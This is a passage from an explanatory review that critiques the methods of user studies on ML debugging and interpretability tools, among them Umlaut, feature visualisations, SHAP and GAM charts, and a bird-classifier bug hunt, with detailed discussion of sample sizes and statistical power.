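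Schoop and colleagues could have distinguished between these possibilities by recording when each person found each bug. If the baseline scores were still rising at 15 minutes, a longer session would probably have narrowed the gap. A short limit can also understate a tool's benefit if people need weeks of practice to use it well.

### Bugs that match the tool

Umlaut has a warning for each of the six planted bugs, so the test favours the tool.

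Schoop and colleagues gave priority to checks for mistakes that are common in online questions and open-source projects, and they planted bugs of varying severity from different stages of development. They write that they aimed to make experts' existing rules available to more people, not to invent new rules or outperform experts. Given that aim, it makes sense to test whether people can act on a correct warning, but the study does not show how often a developer with an unknown bug would get such a warning.

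Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested that without human participants in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. They ran Umlaut and three similar tools on 22 faulty networks. Thirteen of these had one artificial fault each, and the other nine came from real questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and had 24 known faults in total. Umlaut identified four of the 13 artificial faults and two of the 24 real ones.

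Umlaut seems to miss faults mainly because it does not check for them. Six of the artificial faults involved activation functions or learning rates, which Umlaut checks, and it caught four of them. It caught none of the other seven, which included a wrong optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a wrong number of epochs. Some faults have several good repairs, so a tool may be right even if it does not suggest the expected one. When Humbatova and colleagues allowed for this, the average share of faults that Umlaut identified rose only from 21% to 25%.

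These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit outside the study. If Umlaut only helps with bugs it detects, and it detects a quarter of all bugs, an advantage of one bug in three becomes one in twelve. The true figure depends on which mistakes a developer makes, and beginners may make more of the ones Umlaut covers.

False alarms would reduce the benefit further. Umlaut recommended a softmax layer for 20 of the 22 networks, although most already had one. Humbatova and colleagues ignored this advice when they scored the tool, but a developer would have to work out that it was wrong. In *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), Umlaut likewise reported a faulty activation function in every program tested. According to *DeepFD* (2022), many of the false alarms arise because Umlaut assumes that a network sorts things into categories. Users can tell Umlaut that their network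 predicts a number instead.

Schoop and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss errors and raise false alarms, and they warned participants about false alarms before the session. The participant who read the second program more carefully also feared "autograder-driven development", in which programmers stop examining anything the tool has not flagged. Neither program contained a bug outside Umlaut's checks, so this habit could not lower anyone's score, and the study could not measure the effect of trusting the tool too much. Adding one such bug to each program would have tested whether people find it less often with Umlaut than without it, which would be a drawback to weigh against the tool's benefit.

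Recruiting more people would not have solved this problem, because the six bugs would still not have been a random sample of bugs.

### What developers would use instead

A code editor and web search were a realistic baseline for 2021, and in some ways the study made debugging without the tool easier than it would normally be. Schoop and colleagues kept the program short partly so that people could understand all of it without the tool. Participants also knew the program had bugs, which a developer facing a silent failure may not suspect.

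Umlaut combines automatic checks, written explanations, suggested code and interactive graphs, so comparing debugging with and without it does not show which part helped. The study supports the tool as a whole but provides little evidence about visualisation in particular. A plain list of the same warnings, which Umlaut already prints in the command line, might have worked just as well. Comparing the full web page with this list would show whether the graphs and links add anything. Another useful baseline would be a printed page of ten common mistakes, which costs almost nothing and might have led people to several of the bugs.

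The way developers ordinarily work has also changed since 2021. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave the same 22 faulty programs to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to list possible faults. It identified an average of 84% of the known faults, compared with 21% for Umlaut. For the real programs, the figures were 62% and 7%. GPT-4 typically made six or seven suggestions per program, and many did not match a known fault, but its precision was still higher than Umlaut's.

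The comparison may overstate GPT-4's ability on the real programs, since they came from public web pages that could have been in its training data. However, it did even better on the artificial faults, finding all 13. The experiment also didn't include developers, who would still have to choose among the suggestions. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are considerably better at programming. If Schoop and colleagues repeated their study now, a fair baseline would have to include an AI assistant, and much of Umlaut's advantage might disappear.

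The study also reveals little about debugging large present-day models. Schoop and colleagues connected Umlaut to two larger image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, and reintroduced four of the six bugs. The same warnings appeared, so the checks are not limited to tiny networks. But no participants debugged these classifiers, and both are very small compared with a modern language model. Schoop and colleagues accept that new types of network may need different checks and acceptable ranges. Schoop's doctoral thesis, *Exploratory and Explanatory Tools for ML Application Development* (2022), reprints the 2021 study with the same results and essentially the same limitations.

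People in the study could test a theory by retraining the network in under a minute, so a false alarm wasted little of their time. When a large model takes weeks to train, a correct early warning is far more useful, but a false one could lead a team to stop an expensive run unnecessarily.

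## Feature visualisations tested with many predictions per person

Each participant in the Umlaut study had only three bugs to find in each program, so one lucky guess was worth a third of the marks. Researchers who test feature visualisations can measure each person more precisely, because a question takes a few seconds and a participant can answer dozens in a session. The first such study had only ten participants in its main experiment. The researchers were surprised to find that ordinary photographs helped people predict a network's behaviour better than images synthesised for that purpose.

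### Synthetic images against photographs

A feature visualisation is an image that a computer synthesises to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. The unit is usually one filter, and its activation is the average over its feature map. Starting from random noise, the computer calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the activation, makes those changes, and repeats this up to thousands of times. The raw results look noisy, so researchers add rules that favour smoother or more natural images.

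Feature visualisations are appealing because they might isolate what a unit responds to. If the photographs that strongly activate a unit all show birds, the unit might be responding to feathers, beaks or the sky behind them. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation. However, the constraints that make the image readable may also make it represent the network less accurately, and researchers often publish hand-picked examples.

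Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested a popular method that Olah and colleagues had published in 2017. They applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. One trial went as follows:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that excite a unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that push its activation as low as possible on the other.
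2. Two new photographs appear between them. One excites the unit strongly and the other has the opposite effect.
3. The participant decides which photograph belongs with the strong images, and clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside it to show how confident they are. There is no time limit.
4. A green frame marks the right answer.

Someone who notices that the strong images all contain stripes can pick a zebra over a plain wall, while guessing gives the right answer half the time.

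The ten participants all knew convolutional networks. Each judged the same 45 units under three conditions: with synthetic reference images, with photographs, and with no reference images. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% without references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants who saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

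Borowski and colleagues give margins of ±4 points for synthetic images and ±2 for photographs. These are two standard errors, calculated from the ten participants' individual scores, so they reflect how much those scores differed. For synthetic images, a standard error of 2 points across ten people implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. If a person with a true accuracy of 82% answers 45 questions, their score varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to 5.7 points. Chance could therefore account for almost all of the differences between participants, who were probably about equally good at the task.

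### Why 450 answers are not 450 people

Ten people who answer 45 questions each give 450 answers per condition, but they are still a sample of ten people. Suppose people's true accuracy, the share they would get right over endless trials, averages 80% and has a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the group's average is:

SE = √( (τ² + σ²/m) / N )

N is the number of people and m is the number of trials per person. τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across people (8 points), and σ is the chance variation in a single answer, which is about 39 points because an answer can only be right or wrong.

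| People | Trials each | Total answers | Actual standard error | Standard error if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 45 | 450 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 450 | 4,500 | 2.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 45 | 4,500 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

More trials make each person's score more precise by shrinking σ²/m, but they don't change τ², the variance between people. With ten people, the standard error can't fall below 2.5 points, however many trials each person completes.

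Answers from the same person resemble each other, since somebody who is good at the task gets most of them right. In this example, the 4,500 answers from ten people give about as much information as 240 independent ones. A researcher who treated them all as independent would report less than a quarter of the real margin of error.

Extra trials per person don't make the sample more representative. Borowski and colleagues' experts had an average age of 27, with a standard deviation of less than two years, so another thousand trials from each would not show how a 50-year-old radiologist would perform.

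A within-subjects comparison removes much of this variation between people, but it does not remove any differences in how much photographs help each person.

Answers about the same unit also resemble each other, because a confusing unit lowers everyone's score. All ten participants judged the same 45 units, nine of which the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues handled the similarity between answers from the same person by averaging each person's answers into one score per condition and comparing the ten pairs of scores. This is sound and simple, but it does not account for chance in the choice of units.

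A mixed model handles people and units together. In its simplest form, it is:

log-odds of a right answer = average + effect of photographs + person's adjustment + unit's adjustment

The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), express a probability p on a scale without limits. The model estimates how widely the adjustments vary and includes this variation in the uncertainty of the average and of the effect. Researchers should usually also let the effect of photographs vary between people and between units. Otherwise, the model treats the effect as the same for every person and unit, and may still understate the uncertainty. With ten people, its estimate of how much people vary will be rough.

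### Each participant as a separate experiment

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studies that collect many observations from a few people. Their examples include Ebbinghaus, who worked out how memory fades by testing only himself, and vision science, where researchers often publish data from two or three observers, many of them lab members. In their view, vision science has had nothing like social psychology's failed replications.

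In this approach, each participant is a complete experiment, and the next participant is a replication. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes the same reasoning in research on animals. Smith and Little argue that averaging over a large group can hide differences in how individuals behave, and that researchers too often add participants to make up for poor measurement. They do not claim that every small study is reliable. Their best examples combine precise measures with exact theories, and the observers in vision experiments tend to differ little from one another.

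*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on power analysis, objects to small samples because they miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. This conflicts less than it seems to with Smith and Little's position, because they have in mind designs with high power for each individual.

The GoogLeNet study does not quite meet that standard. With 45 answers per condition, the difference between one person's two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point advantage for photographs would usually not be significant for that person. Each participant would need about 175 trials per condition to give 80% power to detect it. The evidence therefore comes from the average of ten similar people, and checking the result with a larger and more varied group was sensible.

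### Predicting what happens when part of an image disappears

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison with 260 online workers. Half saw synthetic reference images and half saw photographs, and each completed only nine scored trials. The researchers chose the sample size by simulating a mixed model, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Participants were again more accurate with photographs (84%) than with synthetic images (65%), so the result did not depend on a laboratory or on experts.

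Zimmermann and colleagues' main experiment used a harder task than the original, in which a participant could match a bird to other birds without knowing whether the unit responded to feathers or beaks. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy, the square hid the region that contributed most to the unit's activation. In the other, the square was placed to keep the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which requires some idea of what causes the activation.

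The researchers assigned 50 online workers to each of five conditions, and each worker completed 18 scored trials, each on a different unit. Workers given synthetic reference images were right about 67% of the time. Those given photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the important region were right 66% to 67% of the time, and those given no reference images were right 60% of the time.

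The 60% that people scored without visualisations is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because people can do fairly well by assuming that the network responds to the main object in a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues found that this rule alone gave 63%. Measured against the 60% baseline, the visualisations added about seven percentage points.

The large advantage of photographs had also disappeared. They may have helped in the original task mainly because one photograph is easy to match with another. Given the margins of error, a true difference of about five points in either direction is still plausible, so the new result does not prove that photographs and synthetic images are equally useful.

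Careless answers probably don't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online workers.

### Comparing nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the original task to test whether people find newer and larger networks easier to understand. They compared nine networks. To draw conclusions about a whole network, they needed a good sample of its units as well as enough people.

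They accordingly treated units as the sample in their power analysis. In a pilot study, the average scores of two networks differed by 10 points, and the standard deviation between units was 15 points. They calculated that they needed 86 units per network, but settled on 84 because this fitted 63 participants with 40 scored trials each. Every unit received 30 answers, each from a different person. With this much variation between units, the average score of 84 random units has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 5 points for nine units.

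People shown photographs were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both.

The researchers collected about 133,000 responses and kept 76,000, after discarding those from people who failed attention checks, worked implausibly fast or took part twice. They estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000.

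### VITAL and the missing photographs

Researchers have continued to improve the synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps generated images closer to natural ones by fixing part of their mathematical description. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces inside the network are distributed similarly to those from about 50 real photographs, or pieces of photographs.

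In Görgün and colleagues' main user study, 58 volunteers rated images from 1 to 5 and described some of them in their own words. VITAL did best. They then reused the 2021 test with 42 participants and a different network. For nine units inside the network, participants were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with Olah and colleagues' older method.

Each method received 126 answers, three per person, and these percentages match 120, 112 and 110 right answers. VITAL therefore led MACO by eight answers, a difference with a p-value of about 0.10 under Fisher's exact test. Each method had only 14 answers per unit, so a single unit that MACO visualised badly could account for the whole lead. Görgün and colleagues write that the results "confirm" VITAL's superiority, which is too strong.

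The questions also seem to have been much easier than in 2021, when people using the older method were right about 67% of the time. A ceiling effect may therefore have hidden differences between the methods. Görgün and colleagues also tested four output units, for which participants' accuracy reached 100% with both VITAL and another method, DeepInversion.

The more important problem is that the test compared synthetic images only with each other. Participants had done better with photographs than with synthetic images in the original task, and equally well with both in the occlusion task, so photographs were the obvious baseline. They are especially relevant to VITAL, which needs real photographs to make its images. A user could look at those photographs instead, and the study does not show that turning them into a new image helps.

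*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a pilot test of another method, in which four people and two AI models rated images for 100 features without knowing which method had produced them. Hiding the methods was a good precaution, and 100 features is a reasonable number, but four people are a weak basis for claims about human readers, and adding AI raters does not strengthen it.

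### Whether the test stands in for real work

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that their task closely mirrors how researchers study units in practice. This is partly true. Researchers do look at images that strongly activate a unit and guess what it responds to. The test checks whether such a guess predicts anything, and its answers are known.

But people can score above chance without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carried almost no information about what excited it. If participants had needed the strong images, they would have scored 50%, the same as guessing. They scored 60.0% for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weak images.

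Colin and colleagues treated all the answers as independent, so their margins of error are probably too narrow. If people's true accuracy varied by 8 points, the 95% interval for ViT-B/32 would widen from 51.3–55.9% to about 50.4–56.8%. The shortcut clearly worked for ResNet-50, but the evidence for ViT-B/32 is weaker. Colin and colleagues note that subtracting these baselines reverses ResNet-50's earlier lead of 83% to 80%, but the reversed lead is only three or four points and could come from errors in the baselines alone.

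Another weakness is that the standard task uses the most extreme photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues made the photographs in the middle slightly less extreme, and accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Someone investigating a network usually cares about what a unit does with ordinary inputs, so the 80% scores overstate how much the reference images would help them.

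Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between ten experts and thirteen laypeople, and concluded that future studies could recruit laypeople. The result may also mean that the task mostly measures how well people match pictures. The comparison was too small to settle whether expertise matters, since it would reliably have detected only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

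Colin and colleagues propose two tasks in which there is no wrong photograph to rule out. Participants either click where they expect a feature to be active in a new photograph, or describe the feature in words. The researchers used these tasks to compare six networks, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants were most confident when describing the features of the network DINOv2, yet its features were the hardest to locate. Their location score was 71 for DINOv2 and 86 for a similar-sized network trained on labelled images, on a scale where 50 is chance. These tasks are closer to what a researcher does when naming a feature, although the "right" location is an estimate from another explanation method.

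Even a perfect test of one unit would cover only a small part of a practitioner's job. An engineer with a faulty classifier has to find out which of thousands of units matter, notice that one of them responds to something it shouldn't, and decide what to change. In the test, she would only have to choose the correct one of two photographs. A visualisation that wouldn't help her in the test may still be useful in her job, for example if an odd texture leads her to check the training data.

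The task is therefore more useful for ruling out poor visualisations than for proving that good ones help with real work. If people can barely predict a unit's response to extreme photographs, they are unlikely to predict its behaviour on ordinary ones. But high scores may not carry over to practical work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with meals, people's preferred explanation changed when the task did. Researchers could test this by asking people to find planted faults using the same visualisations, and checking whether the methods that do best in the prediction task also help people find the most faults.

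## Data scientists using interpretability tools, from eleven observed to 197 surveyed

Most participants in the studies so far were students or online workers. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists instead. They interviewed six about common problems in their work, watched eleven others look for those problems with a visual tool, and then surveyed 197. The eleven missed most of the faults in the data but felt confident that they understood the charts. Very few of those surveyed could explain what the charts measured.

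Both models in the study used a table of census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and neither was a neural network. The results therefore show how practitioners treat an explanation on their screen, but not how well people understand the inside of a network.

### Two ways to explain a prediction

Half of the study used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

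log-odds of a high income = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns during training. A data scientist can plot the curve for age and see exactly how the model uses age, because the curve is part of the model. Kaur and colleagues used the GAM in the InterpretML software package.

The other half used SHAP, a package that explains an already trained model, in this case LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is too complicated to plot directly. SHAP takes the gap between one person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose a woman's score is 1.5 above average. Knowing only her age would account for 0.4 of this, leaving 1.1 for education. Knowing only her education would account for 0.9, leaving 0.6 for age. SHAP averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs, so it credits age with 0.5 and education with 1.0.

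Both packages show a ranking of the most important inputs, a plot for a single input, and an explanation of one person's prediction. The two models were about equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

### Eleven people and six common problems

The six interviewees worked at a large technology company and described problems they often had when building models. Kaur and colleagues sorted these into six themes and built each theme into the next stage. This made the choice of faults fairer than in the Umlaut study, where every planted bug had a matching warning in the tool.

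| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Age replaced with the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data that change over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
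| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples to debug from | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The eleven participants came from an internal mailing list at a large technology company. They included researchers, data scientists and an intern, and had spent an average of two years in their current roles. Six were randomly assigned to use the GAM and five to use SHAP. Each received a printed tutorial and a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. After exploring the data and the model, they answered ten questions, six of them about the problems in the table.

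The scoring was generous, giving participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests. They were still credited with an average of only 2.5 problems each, according to the paper (the counts in the table work out at 2.6). Even that average overstates their performance, because a question about using a 1994 model today largely gives away the answer. For the four faults in the data itself, participants noticed something in only 11 of 44 cases. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

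Watching people work showed how they went wrong. The badly filled-in ages made the predicted income spike at 38, which should have looked odd. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest confidence rating, but the test used the same faulty data, so the agreement proved nothing. Others trusted the tools because the tools were popular. Two participants instead more or less gave up on the tool, and one complained that it was only a visualisation and offered no interpretation.

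Kaur and colleagues call excessive reliance "misuse" and the opposite "disuse". The two need different remedies. A clearer axis label might help someone who cannot tell what a number means, but it would not help someone who checks a chart against the same flawed data it was built from. A researcher who had started with a questionnaire would probably not have thought to ask about that mistake.

Eleven people were also enough to refute the claim that 95% of data scientists would notice the problem at 38. If that claim were true, the chance that seven or more of eleven would miss it would be less than one in a million. But eleven people are too few to estimate the share who would notice it precisely. Four of the eleven did, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 11% to 69%.

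### What the survey added

Kaur and colleagues recruited people for the survey through the company's mailing lists and social media. They accepted anyone who rated their machine learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. They received 253 responses and discarded 56 that contained gibberish or the same text in every answer. The remaining 197 people took about 44 minutes on average.

The survey used the same data, models and tools, but showed participants the results of commands that the eleven observed data scientists had commonly run, rather than letting them explore. They answered multiple-choice questions about the charts, described what the axes meant, and rated whether the model was ready for deployment.

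Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four conditions, which paired either GAM or SHAP with either normal or manipulated charts. They manipulated charts by rearranging the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. If people were reading the explanations critically, they should have found the manipulated ones less reasonable.

Survey respondents did not find the manipulated charts significantly less reasonable than the normal ones. People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident in the model itself, so they had noticed something, but they were about as willing to deploy it as the others. With roughly 100 people per version, the survey would have reliably detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

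Only 5.6% of participants accurately explained the axis showing each input's score in the chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. Around half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these thought it showed the model's prediction or the person's actual income category. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 197, so they may cover only some of the participants. Most of the percentages would fit a group of 107. Even with a group that small, the 95% interval for the 5.6% would end at about 12%, so it is safe to conclude that accurate explanations were rare among people like these.

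This test was demanding because somebody who repeated the axis label got no credit for an accurate answer, though they might still have known which input mattered most. The multiple-choice questions measured that simpler skill. People did better on them with the GAM than with SHAP, and reported less mental effort. Three of the study's authors, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had helped to develop InterpretML, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the comparison.

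When asked about deployment, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating, 14.2% were neutral, and the remaining 67.5% leaned towards deploying it (95% interval about 61% to 74%). If seven of the eleven observed people had leaned that way, the interval would have been 31% to 89%. Only the survey could therefore support the claim that most participants would deploy a flawed model. But the 67.5% combines people who saw normal charts with people who saw manipulated ones, so it does not describe any situation data scientists would meet at work. The survey also did not repeat all six problems, and it cannot show how many people would overlook the duplicate categories.

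Some of the smaller findings are less secure. Kaur and colleagues planned five comparisons for each of eight outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If none of the 40 differences were real, we would still expect two to look significant. They also describe as strong a correlation of −0.17 between experience and confidence in the explanations. It would account for about 3% of the variation, and with 197 people its p-value is about 0.02, not below 0.01 as reported. However, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis.

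### Testing whether the charts were to blame

Neither stage included people working without a tool. The eleven data scientists might have missed just as many problems with their ordinary methods, in which case the charts made no difference.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added the missing baseline, a group that had an ordinary notebook with no built-in explanations. In this between-subjects experiment, 119 practitioners answered questions about Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who survived. Of the other four groups, two had charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google.

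The people with charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as the people without them, but their answers were 17% less accurate. They seem to have stopped once they found a plausible explanation, which is also the paper's interpretation. The interactive dashboards were meant to encourage more careful thought, but their users were also less accurate and found the work harder.

This is better evidence of over-trust than the 2020 study provides, because it shows what similar people did without the charts. In the 2020 study, more experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but in the 2024 study, experience did not seem to protect people from settling for a plausible answer. With about 24 people per condition, the 2024 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between two conditions, so it is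 weak evidence that experience makes no difference.

### Twelve experts and eleven novices

In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, studied experience directly. They gave 23 people a notebook with the Titanic data, a model made of decision trees, and SHAP charts. Participants thought aloud while they explored, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

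Identifying experts was difficult. The researchers first advertised on LinkedIn and Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. They discarded this round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and trusted contacts. In 2020, removing gibberish had caught many careless answers, but that filter would no longer work because a language model's answers are fluent and often correct.

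The test had 31 questions. People who scored from 33% to 66% were meant to count as novices and those who scored 67% or more as experts, but the researchers could change someone's group after an interview about their experience. They write that they did this in rare cases, but their table of participants shows that seven of the eleven novices scored above 67% and one expert scored 45%. One expert and one novice shared the highest score, 93.55%. The groups therefore depended heavily on the interviews. That may have been sensible, since a test of general AI knowledge does not measure skill at analysing data, but another team could not easily reproduce the division.

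The term "expert" is also generous, since all the participants were aged 30 or under and half of the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience. The study compares people at the start of their careers with people slightly further along.

The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues write that the novices performed better, which they attribute to the novices reading the charts more thoroughly. But the gap is only two-thirds of a question, and its 95% interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices', so either group could be better, or there could be no difference. A study of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more.

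The observations are more useful. Experts usually started with a question about the data and used SHAP to check their ideas, often writing their own code as well. Novices started with the charts and built their understanding of the data around them. Novices spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts. They also preferred simple bar charts to the denser plots that experts liked.

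Both approaches led to errors. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and so dismissed a chart that correctly showed a fault. Only two experts distinguished these problems from faults in SHAP itself. One novice recalled from an earlier chart that men were more likely to survive, and accepted a prediction because it seemed to agree. In fact, women were much more likely to survive, as another novice read from the charts.

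Three researchers labelled the transcripts before the expert and novice categories were put back, which made it harder for them to see what they expected in each group. Still, a study of 23 people can show only that these habits exist. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that mixed teams might catch more errors, but everyone in the study worked alone.

### Looking for bugs in a bird classifier

The models in the studies by Kaur and by Naqvi used tabular data. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of an image classifier, which is closer to the subject of the earlier sections. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise ten species of birds and gave it several faults. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other species appeared with one, so the network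 learned to use the cactus to identify the woodpecker.

Eighteen practitioners each spent an hour deciding whether the network was ready to use. They could see its errors, heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction, and lists of the visual features it associated with each species. They thought aloud, and when they found a bug, the researcher asked how they would fix it. Each bug earned half a point, or a full point if they suggested a suitable repair.

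Participants found 3.5 bugs on average, and some experienced ones found seven. The results show that practitioners can use such explanations to find faults, but not how much the explanations contributed, because nobody searched for the same bugs with only the photographs and the error rates. The researchers also helped by raising four particular failures for discussion after letting participants explore. Participants did not consider that a correct prediction might rest on the wrong feature until somebody prompted them, which would not happen for an engineer working alone.

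Three of the seven participants with the most experience in computer vision found fewer than two bugs. They did not want to search for bugs by examining the network's features, and one cared only about a kind of error that the tool did not cover. Balayn and colleagues report that they left these three out of their graphs, but people who reject a tool's approach are an important part of the result. If the average of 3.5 bugs also excludes them, counting them with one bug each would lower it to 3.1.

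The mistakes resemble those in the SHAP studies. One participant decided from a few images that the network relied too much on colour, then looked only for more examples of this and not for other bugs. Some assumed that anything the network used to make a correct prediction must be a good feature. On that assumption, the cactus would count as a good feature if the network labelled the woodpecker correctly.

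### When students can stand in for professionals

Whether students can represent professionals depends on the task. The less experienced participants in Naqvi and colleagues' study answered questions about charts roughly as well as the others, but a study of ordinary debugging shows that results can be very different on harder tasks.

In *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues asked people to repair 27 real bugs in two widely used C programs. The study involved no machine learning or visualisation tool. They first tried it on five student volunteers, chosen as the most experienced of a larger group, who submitted five repairs between them in seven hours. The researchers concluded that they needed professionals, and twelve people, eleven software engineers and a researcher, eventually completed the main study.

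*How Developers Debug Software*, a later poster by the same team, compares one bug in eight hours for a student with 27 bugs in 21.5 hours for a professional. The real gap was somewhat smaller, because the twelve professionals submitted 291 repairs, about 24 each, and only 170 of those were correct, about 14 each. They still submitted repairs about eight times as fast as the students.

Five students are enough to detect a gap that large, but not to explain it. The students worked under supervision in a laboratory, while the professionals worked remotely, could use their own tools and received $540. The professionals also had about three days to learn the programs, and their repairs became more accurate as they worked through more bugs. The students worked on only the first few bugs, while the programs were still unfamiliar. Larger comparisons have a similar difficulty. *Further Evidence on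 a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (2025) compares 62 students with 42 professionals on the same Java program, but the two groups worked in somewhat different conditions.

The pilot also shows that a test of a debugging tool could easily have a floor effect. Researchers who recruited students like these might wrongly conclude that the tool was useless.

Böhme and colleagues also combined observation with a survey, but unlike Kaur, they ran the survey first. They asked 180 people about their habits, and the answers shaped what they looked for in the observations. In the survey, 95% said that they check a repair by trying to reproduce the original bug. The observations showed that this check guarantees little, which the survey alone could not have shown. Of the submitted repairs, 97% passed the test that had revealed the bug, but only 58% were correct.

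### Who agrees to take part

Professionals are a selected group too, because few of them have the time or the inclination to join a study.

| Study | People who responded, qualified or were invited | People in the final sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues, observation | 24 volunteers | 11 | 46% |
| Kaur and colleagues, survey | 253 responses | 197 | 78% |
| Naqvi and colleagues | 108 qualified | 23 | 21% |
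| Böhme and colleagues | 89 invited | 12 | 13% |

Why a study loses participants matters as much as how many it loses. Kaur and colleagues excluded volunteers who worked too far away to meet in person, and distance probably has little to do with how well someone reads charts. But the people who finished three days of debugging may have been unusually skilled, patient or interested in the money. If the others stayed away because they expected to struggle, the average repair time underestimates how long developers in general would take.

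Researchers can fill a study much faster by asking people they know. Balayn and colleagues used their own networks, searched professional social networks, and asked their first eight participants to suggest others. Recruiting this way reaches busy specialists who ignore advertisements, and makes it easier to confirm that they are who they claim to be. Naqvi and colleagues had good reason to do the same after their experience with public recruitment.

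The cost is that acquaintances may be kinder to the researchers, as the phone experiment in Bangalore would suggest, and may resemble one another. Colleagues often learn the same methods and share opinions about which tools are worth using. If participants come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the results of people in the same group, the sample is worth roughly this many independent people:

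effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Suppose 18 participants come from six workplaces, three from each, and the correlation r between participants from the same workplace is 0.3. The effective sample size is then 18/1.6, or about 11. Researchers can limit this loss by accepting only one or two people from each workplace, and can also report how many participants they knew beforehand.

People who helped design a tool are valuable in a formative study but poor judges of the finished product, because they know why each button is there, may have asked for it themselves, and have practised with earlier versions. Balayn and colleagues developed their tool through interviews and design sessions with 18 participants, changing it after each design session, and then tested it with 18. Such sessions can remove faults that would otherwise spoil the test, but anyone who attends both has an advantage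 over a new user. A team with few experts should therefore decide before the first design session which of them to save for the final test.

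## PatchLens, from thirteen students to sixty-one learners

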